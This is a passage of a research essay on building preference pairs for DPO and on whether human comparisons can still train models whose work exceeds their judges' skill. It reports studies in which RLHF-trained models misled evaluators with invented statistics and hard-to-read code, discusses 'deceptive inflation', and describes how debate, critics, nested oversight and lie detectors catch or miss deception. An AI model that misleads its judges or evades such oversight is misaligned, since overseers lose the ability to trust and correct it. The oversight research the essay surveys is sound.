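4. The provisional model writes seven more outputs. If the current model scores the best of them above the chosen output, it becomes the new chosen output.
5. DPO on the revised pairs, again starting from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

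With Llama3.1-8B, this method achieved a 29.44% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding. Wang and colleagues ran their method for two rounds and ordinary self-rewarding for four so that both used similar amounts of compute.

Some of this gain may come from having more candidates to pick from, rather than from mixing old and new models. The method picks the chosen and rejected outputs from 14 candidates each, while ordinary self-rewarding picks both from seven. Even if every candidate came from the same bell curve, the extra candidates would raise the expected gap from 2.7$s$ to 3.4$s$. A fairer comparison would give ordinary self-rewarding more samples too.

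### Damaged or improved text

Developers can also create a quality gap by editing one output. For example, a developer can change a sign or delete a necessary step in a sound proof, then label the original as chosen. Or an editor can improve a model's draft, and the draft is labeled as rejected. Geng and colleagues suggest both deliberate damage and light human edits as ways to use weak data.

Edited pairs can be nearly identical in length and style, which removes many superficial cues, but the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. A policy can learn to avoid a misplaced sign without getting better at noticing a bad assumption. Asking a model to write a worse version from scratch gives less control. In Yang and colleagues' legal documents, for example, the better version was nearly always longer.

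### Prompts on which the candidates differ

The developer can choose prompts on which the outputs are likely to differ, without changing the outputs themselves. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* to reduce the number of human judgements needed to compare finished models. They ran both models on every prompt and recorded the probability each model gave to each token it wrote. They measured how much the two lists of probabilities differed and showed people the prompts with the largest differences first.

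For two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of the prompts produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, they produced 22% fewer. The effect was much smaller between model families. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, choosing prompts by one measure of difference cut ties by 10%, and choosing them by another raised ties by 1%.

The method compares the models' confidence rather than the content of their outputs, so two opposite answers can look similar if both models were equally sure. Boubdir and colleagues also warn that the method over-represents prompts where the models differ most, so they recommend using it to decide what to label first, not to discard the rest. A win rate from the top-ranked fifth of prompts would not describe performance on ordinary ones.

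Olmo 3 used a related rule in reinforcement learning, dropping prompts whose sampled outputs all received the same reward, since such prompts give the model nothing to learn from.

### The gap or the chosen output?

Selecting the best of $N$ widens the gap, but it also improves the chosen output. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the better chosen output accounts for most of the benefit. They started from the same version of Tülu 3 as Geng and colleagues and used a reward model to build sets of pairs that varied in the size of the gap and the quality of the chosen output.

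| Change to the pairs | Held fixed | Gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen outputs | Gap, approximately | 7.1 to 8.7 |
| Wider gap | General level of chosen quality | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Wider gap | The chosen outputs themselves | 0.8 to 1.4 |

The last row best isolates the effect of the gap, because only the rejected outputs changed. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pairing the best output with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst. With eight samples, using a random output instead of the worst reduces the expected gap from 2.85$s$ to 1.63$s$.

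They also derived the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when chosen and rejected outputs come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, the result is exactly $\pi_c$, so the policy can't surpass the chosen outputs. Pan and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect much more from DPO in general, but they note that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, if an output is 1.5 times as common among chosen outputs as among rejected ones, DPO multiplies its probability by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, before rescaling. The policy can therefore go well beyond the chosen outputs, as the model with 81 bold headings did.

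The source of the rejected outputs also matters. Pan and colleagues showed that when the chosen outputs are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO is nearly the same as imitating the chosen outputs. This is because lowering the probability of a policy's own random samples has no effect on average while all pairs have roughly equal weight. In their experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and imitation scored 35.8. Delta learning avoids this problem because its rejected outputs come from a different, weaker model.

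Both studies find that widening the quality gap stops helping once it is large enough, but they differ on how much it helps if the chosen outputs are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues saw little further gain on an average of 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw large gains on AlpacaEval 2.0. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, better chosen outputs added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but only 0.7 on a test of school mathematics, so better examples may mostly teach a model to write in the way AlpacaEval's judge prefers.

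### What wide gaps fail to teach

Training on pairs with a wide quality gap can repeat distinctions the model has already learned. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The rejected answers always came from the same weak model, while the chosen ones came from increasingly capable models. An AI judge rated how well the steps in each answer followed from one another, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers was 0.96 points in the narrowest set and 2.08 in the widest. As the gap widened, results in mathematics hardly changed, probably because the model was already good at it, but results in science and programming kept improving. Qi and colleagues argue similarly for choosing pairs that are hard for the model to separate. In DPO, the weight on a pair falls from 0.50 to 0.05 as the difference between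 the model's own scores for the two outputs rises from 0 to 3, so pairs it has already learned to separate contribute little to training.

Pairs from two different models also differ in superficial ways. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October, show how this creates a shortcut. Suppose the model that writes the chosen outputs uses some feature with probability $p_c$, and the other model uses it with probability $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen output with accuracy

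$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{|p_c-p_r|}{2}$$

If one model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, bullet points alone are enough to tell which model wrote which output with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. Length can also differ between models, and Qwen3-4B's output was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. On school mathematics problems, formatting alone distinguished the outputs well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

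An Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters gained 4.8 points on average when trained on a dataset that an AI judge had ranked, but lost 0.1 points when Curci and colleagues regenerated the outputs with single pairs of models. The other six models they trained also did better with the judged data. During training, policies learned to tell chosen from rejected outputs much more accurately on the single-pair data, but their benchmark scores didn't improve to match. This fits the idea that they were learning to recognise which model had written each output.

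Curci and colleagues did not remove the superficial features and retrain, so they have not shown that these features caused the poor results. Pairs written by Olmo 2 models barely differed in length and still led to poor results. Curci and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of training on judged data with two different 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. How well the method works may depend on which models write the pairs and which model learns from them. Drawing outputs from nine models instead of two improved three of the four policies tested, though they still performed worse than policies trained on judged data.

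Training a reward model only on strong outputs paired with weak ones also causes a problem once the policy has improved. The policy then writes mostly good outputs, and the reward model is as badly prepared to judge them as one trained on stale pairs. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that even a few fresh outputs help. When they drew the rejected outputs from the policy itself for 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen outputs were poor, the same change added only 1.9 points.

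### Which methods still need a person

A person can label any of these pairs without knowing which output is expected to win. They still have to read both outputs, but the developer needs fewer votes per pair. If nobody labels a pair, the developer has to assume which output is better.

| Construction | Assumption if no person labels the pair |
|---|---|
| Best against worst of $N$ | The scorer ranks the extremes correctly |
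| Stronger against weaker model | The stronger model also wrote the better output this time |
| Newer against older version | The newer version improved on this prompt, or its own scores are right |
| Original against edited text | The edit changed quality as intended |
| Prompts on which outputs differ | None, because this method does not say which output is better |

Of these researchers, only Boubdir and colleagues measured the effect on human judges. The others mostly used AI judges or reward models, so the savings in human time are largely predicted from the wider gaps.

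A developer who labels pairs automatically, on the assumption that the stronger model's output is better, can test that assumption cheaply by having people judge 400 randomly chosen pairs. This would show how often people agree with the labels, to within about four percentage points if the true rate is 80%. Even if people agree with the labels for good reasons, the policy may learn only that the chosen outputs are longer. The developer should therefore also check how well length and formatting alone predict the chosen output, and add more source models if these features predict it too well.

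## When outputs exceed the judge's skill

Comparing automatic labels with people's choices only helps if people can tell which output is better. For research-level proofs, legal strategy or large pieces of software, often they can't. One argument concludes from this that human comparison will eventually fail as a way to improve models. It has three premises:

1. Comparisons improve a model only where judges pick the better output more often than chance.
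2. To do that, judges have to check the features on which the outputs differ.
3. As outputs pass the judges' skill, judges can check fewer of those features at a cost anyone would pay.

If all three hold, people's choices will stop improving the model, or will only improve how good its outputs look.

The first premise follows mostly from arithmetic. If judges pick the better output with probability $p$, training pushes the policy towards it with probability $p$ and away from it with probability $1-p$. The net push is $2p-1$, which is 0.9 at 95% accuracy, 0.1 at 55% and zero at 50%. Below 50%, training makes the model worse. The premise is weakest in its use of the word "where", because a model might improve on outputs nobody can judge by learning from outputs people can judge.

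This situation differs from a true tie, although the votes can look similar. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but one has a superficial cue worth 0.8 on the score scale. Judges choose the output without the cue 31% of the time. In a second pair, the output without the cue is better by 3, but judges can see only a tenth of that difference. They choose the better output 38% of the time. The choice matters only in the second pair, where judges usually pick a much worse output.

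Length alone can put an output beyond a judge's reach. Suppose one of two proofs contains a single error, which the judge would recognise on reading that line. A judge who has time to read a share $f$ of each proof finds the error with probability $f$ and otherwise guesses, so the judge's accuracy is

$$f+\frac{1-f}{2}=\frac{1+f}{2}$$

A judge who reads both proofs in full is always right. If the proofs become ten times as long and the reading time stays the same, accuracy falls to 55%, even though the judge is just as skilled and the error is no harder to recognize.

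### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both tasks used 250 questions with known answers. Telling which of two outputs is right requires the same kind of checking, although nobody in these tasks compared two outputs.

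The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, a check similar to the students' own.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
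|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly increased the share of outputs that were correct, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

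Even before training, the readers were right only 57 to 59% of the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so readers could cover about a fifth in their three minutes. For that fraction, the formula above predicts 60% accuracy. The match may be partly luck, since a reader can search for the relevant paragraph, but it suggests the time limit alone explains much of the difficulty.

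The programming results can be used to estimate how often students would pick the correct program when comparing two. If about 35% of the programs were correct, both before and after training, the error rates imply that students approved 66% of correct programs before training and 58% afterwards, while their approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. A student who judged one correct and one wrong program separately, picked the one they approved of and guessed when both verdicts were the same would choose the correct program 68% of the time before training and 55% afterwards. These figures are approximate because the approval rates for wrong programs come from the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

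The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The outputs, however, had changed. The earlier model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The later model's arguments were consistent, and some backed a wrong answer with invented statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on their tests instead of following the code. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet it was easier to recognize as wrong.

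Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training had cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the story at all. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

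Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes. They switched to a newer model that could handle long texts and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people.

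Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many developers have to cut long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is a reasonable way to model a hurried judge, but their original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention cutting texts or withholding the story.

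The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It doesn't affect the finding that people approved more wrong outputs in the later condition. The repeated experiment also fits the second premise fairly well, because the policy had something better to learn than persuasion once the reward source could compare answers with the story.

Judges who can see only part of the work can distort training in another way. In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons discusses "deceptive inflation", in which a model makes its work look better than it is, and "overjustification", in which a model gives up real performance to make its good work more visible. A coding agent that spends its effort on a long report defending a simple fix would be overjustifying. Every statement in the report could be true, but more testing would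 have served the user better.

### Checks that don't need a comparison

The second premise is too strong as stated, because the judge doesn't have to do the checking. A developer can run two programs on a set of tests, or have a computer check two proofs, and learn which one works without anyone reading either.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow treats the hypothesis as refuted in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), though he says he hasn't verified the proof himself. If a second model had offered a rival proof with a hidden flaw, Fortnow could have used Lean to identify the sound one without understanding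 it.

Some human work remains, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the October result and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, though with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof. For another release, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader has to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Translating proofs into Lean is also getting faster. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified a result about fluid flow in 17 hours.

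Long before this, mathematicians often accepted results they hadn't checked. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs, and that sometimes you have to trust the authors and other readers. So an expert can correctly judge which of two proofs is valid by relying on other people's work. But someone or something still has to check the proofs, and the judge has to know whether to trust that check.

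A check covers only what someone built it to cover. The students' own tests passed programs that failed most of the full test set. A valid proof can also be hard to learn from, or prove something of little practical use. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the October result is no better than trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem is still important, but the algorithm is impractical for real problems.

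Developers can combine the two approaches by using checks to remove wrong outputs and having people compare the rest. Petrov and colleagues filtered for correct and complete solutions before comparing the proofs with an AI judge and automatic measures. On 200 sampled solutions, the filter was 93.5% accurate against GPT-5.4's verdicts, after the researchers had settled the discrepancies by hand. People can then focus on clarity and style, where their own reactions are part of what the developer wants to know. The remaining pairs may be closer in quality, but they are less likely to include an output with a hidden fatal error.

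Much professional work has no such check. A court's decision doesn't reliably show how good a legal brief was. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose because of bad facts and a weak one can win because the law is on its side. Advice on strategy has the same problem, and its results may not arrive for years. The only check on an essay or a eulogy may be how readers respond.

Breaking the work into small checkable points doesn't necessarily help. The lawyers in the same study also scored single documents against detailed criteria that other legal experts had written for each task. The higher-level document got the better score only 54.2% of the time, whereas the lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons. Length may explain most of this gap, since the earlier estimate suggests that the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document only 57% of the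 time if both had been equally long. The criteria still captured little of the intended difference in quality.

In science, checking an idea often requires an experiment, and experiments have not become easier to run as fast as ideas have become easier to produce. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined data on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini with a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for verifying AI outputs. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks move to the later stages of research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise reports that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating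 AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy.

A scientist who compares two AI-written hypotheses before anyone has tested them is therefore mostly judging plausibility. This judgment helps decide which experiment to run first, but using it as a training label rewards plausibility. A developer could instead label the pair after the experiment, but this would produce few labels and do so slowly.

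It is less clear how much scientists check AI outputs in everyday use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. This suggests that people know roughly where to be careful, but it doesn't show how often they found errors or how much they checked outside the chat.

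### Help with finding errors

The third premise concerns how much work checking takes, so anything that reduces that work weakens it. Judges can save a lot of work by sharing what they find. Suppose again that each judge can read a tenth of two long proofs, one of which contains an error. A judge working alone is right 55% of the time, and a developer would need about 268 independent votes for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If judges read random parts and could show each other any error they found, 22 would be enough. If ten judges divided the proofs between them, they would be certain to find the error.

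An AI critic can do the searching instead and point the judge to a suspicious line. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, and the critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. Wen and colleagues note that few studies of such aids test them on deliberately misleading text. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out.

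McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

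False alarms matter most when the judge can't check them. Suppose a critic flags a flawed output with probability $h$ and a sound one with probability $w$, and the judge rejects whichever output is flagged, guessing if both or neither are. The judge then picks the sound output with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{h-w}{2}$$

A critic that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 30% of sound ones brings the judge's accuracy to 75%. If the judge can recognize half of the false alarms, accuracy rises to 82.5%. A critic that objects to everything is useless, however many real errors it finds. So critiques work best when an error is hard to find but easy to confirm, like a division by zero on page seven. They help less when the criticism takes expertise to assess, such as a claim that a legal argument would annoy the judge hearing the case.

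Debate is meant to help with this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each can expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the same collection of passages and questions as Wen and colleagues. Human judges who couldn't read the passage, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine, chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Persuasive arguments for wrong answers did less harm here, perhaps because an equally capable opponent replied to each one.

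Other tests of debate have been less encouraging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as the judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information but the debaters were more capable than the judge. These tasks are closer to the situation in the third premise, because many judges of a long proof already have the whole proof in front of them.

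*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how oversight depends on the skill gap. AI systems of different strengths played four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other. Each side's Elo rating in a game rises with its general ability, except at the bottom, where a model can't play at all, and at the top, where extra ability no longer helps. The study then considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The table gives the estimated success rates when the strongest system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability.

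| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A player 400 Elo points behind normally wins 9% of the time, so three of these games give the overseer little or no advantage over that. The overseer does much better in Debate, winning half the time, but that is no better than a coin toss if the judge is choosing between two answers. The rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. Nesting makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

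These figures are a warning about human judges more than a forecast. The games involved no people and pitted the overseer against an opponent trying to win, whereas most outputs that people compare come from models that aren't trying to deceive them. A model that makes honest mistakes should be easier to oversee. But training on people's choices can make honest mistakes resemble deception, because it favours mistakes that people fail to notice.

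Another approach looks for signs of dishonesty inside the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a lie detector that flags outputs for the people labelling them. With a detector that caught 99% of deceptive outputs, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The improvement with size was less consistent with weaker detectors, and 14% is still a lot. Presumably training favours the few deceptive outputs that the detector misses.

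A detector can also work well in one setting and fail in another. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs written by a sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves. Even a perfect lie detector would miss errors that the model represents as true, so it can't replace checking the work.

### Learning from pairs that people can judge

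The argument also assumes that what a model learns from comparisons its judges can make doesn't carry over to outputs beyond their skill. A teacher who has never proved a new theorem can still teach a student to avoid circular arguments, and the student may apply that lesson to mathematics the teacher can't follow.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns and colleagues (2023), tested this idea using a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of a more capable AI. They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the model that supplied the labels. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

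The results were much worse for predicting which of two outputs people prefer, the task most relevant here. Simple training on the weak model's labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. So a strong model doesn't automatically learn what its judges would have chosen if they had been more capable.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. This improved results on the hard problems without any human labels for them. Here, the labels were reliable and only the difficulty changed. A developer could do something similar by asking people to compare only outputs they can check. The result is encouraging for mathematics, where an algebra mistake in a hard problem looks much like one in an easy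 problem. The approach may not carry over as well to business plans, because a bad assumption in a novel plan may not resemble anything in a simple one.

In delta learning, a model learns from the difference between two outputs that are both weaker than its own. Geng and colleagues suggest that choices between human-level outputs might be able to train superhuman models, but they leave this to future work.

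The pattern of the judges' mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose judges label 100 pairs of outputs. They can check 60 of the pairs, and they label those correctly. On the other 40, they pick the more confident output, which is always the worse one. A model that learned to favour quality would match 60 labels, while one that learned to favour quality where judges can check it and confidence elsewhere would match all 100. Training rewards the second rule, and more capable models can learn it more easily. If the 40 mistakes had been random, no rule could have predicted them, and favouring quality would have been the best strategy. Experiments that use a weak model to supply the labels may not reproduce the mistakes people make.

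Removing the 40 bad pairs would stop training from favoring the second rule. But both rules fit the remaining 60 pairs perfectly, so the model could learn either one, depending on what it learned earlier and which rule is easier for it to learn. The developer would also have to know which pairs to remove, and judges can't reliably identify them. In the reading task, people were more often completely confident in wrong answers after the model's training than before.

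Machine-checked mathematics now makes a better test possible. A developer could train a reward model on mathematicians' choices between proofs they can check in full, then test it on pairs of research-level proofs in which one has a subtle gap and Lean has verified the other. The flawed proofs should be at least as well written as the sound ones, so that a reward model that had only learned to recognise good writing would do no better than chance. If the reward model still scored the sound proofs higher, that would be direct evidence that human comparisons can improve a model beyond what the judges can assess, at least in mathematics.
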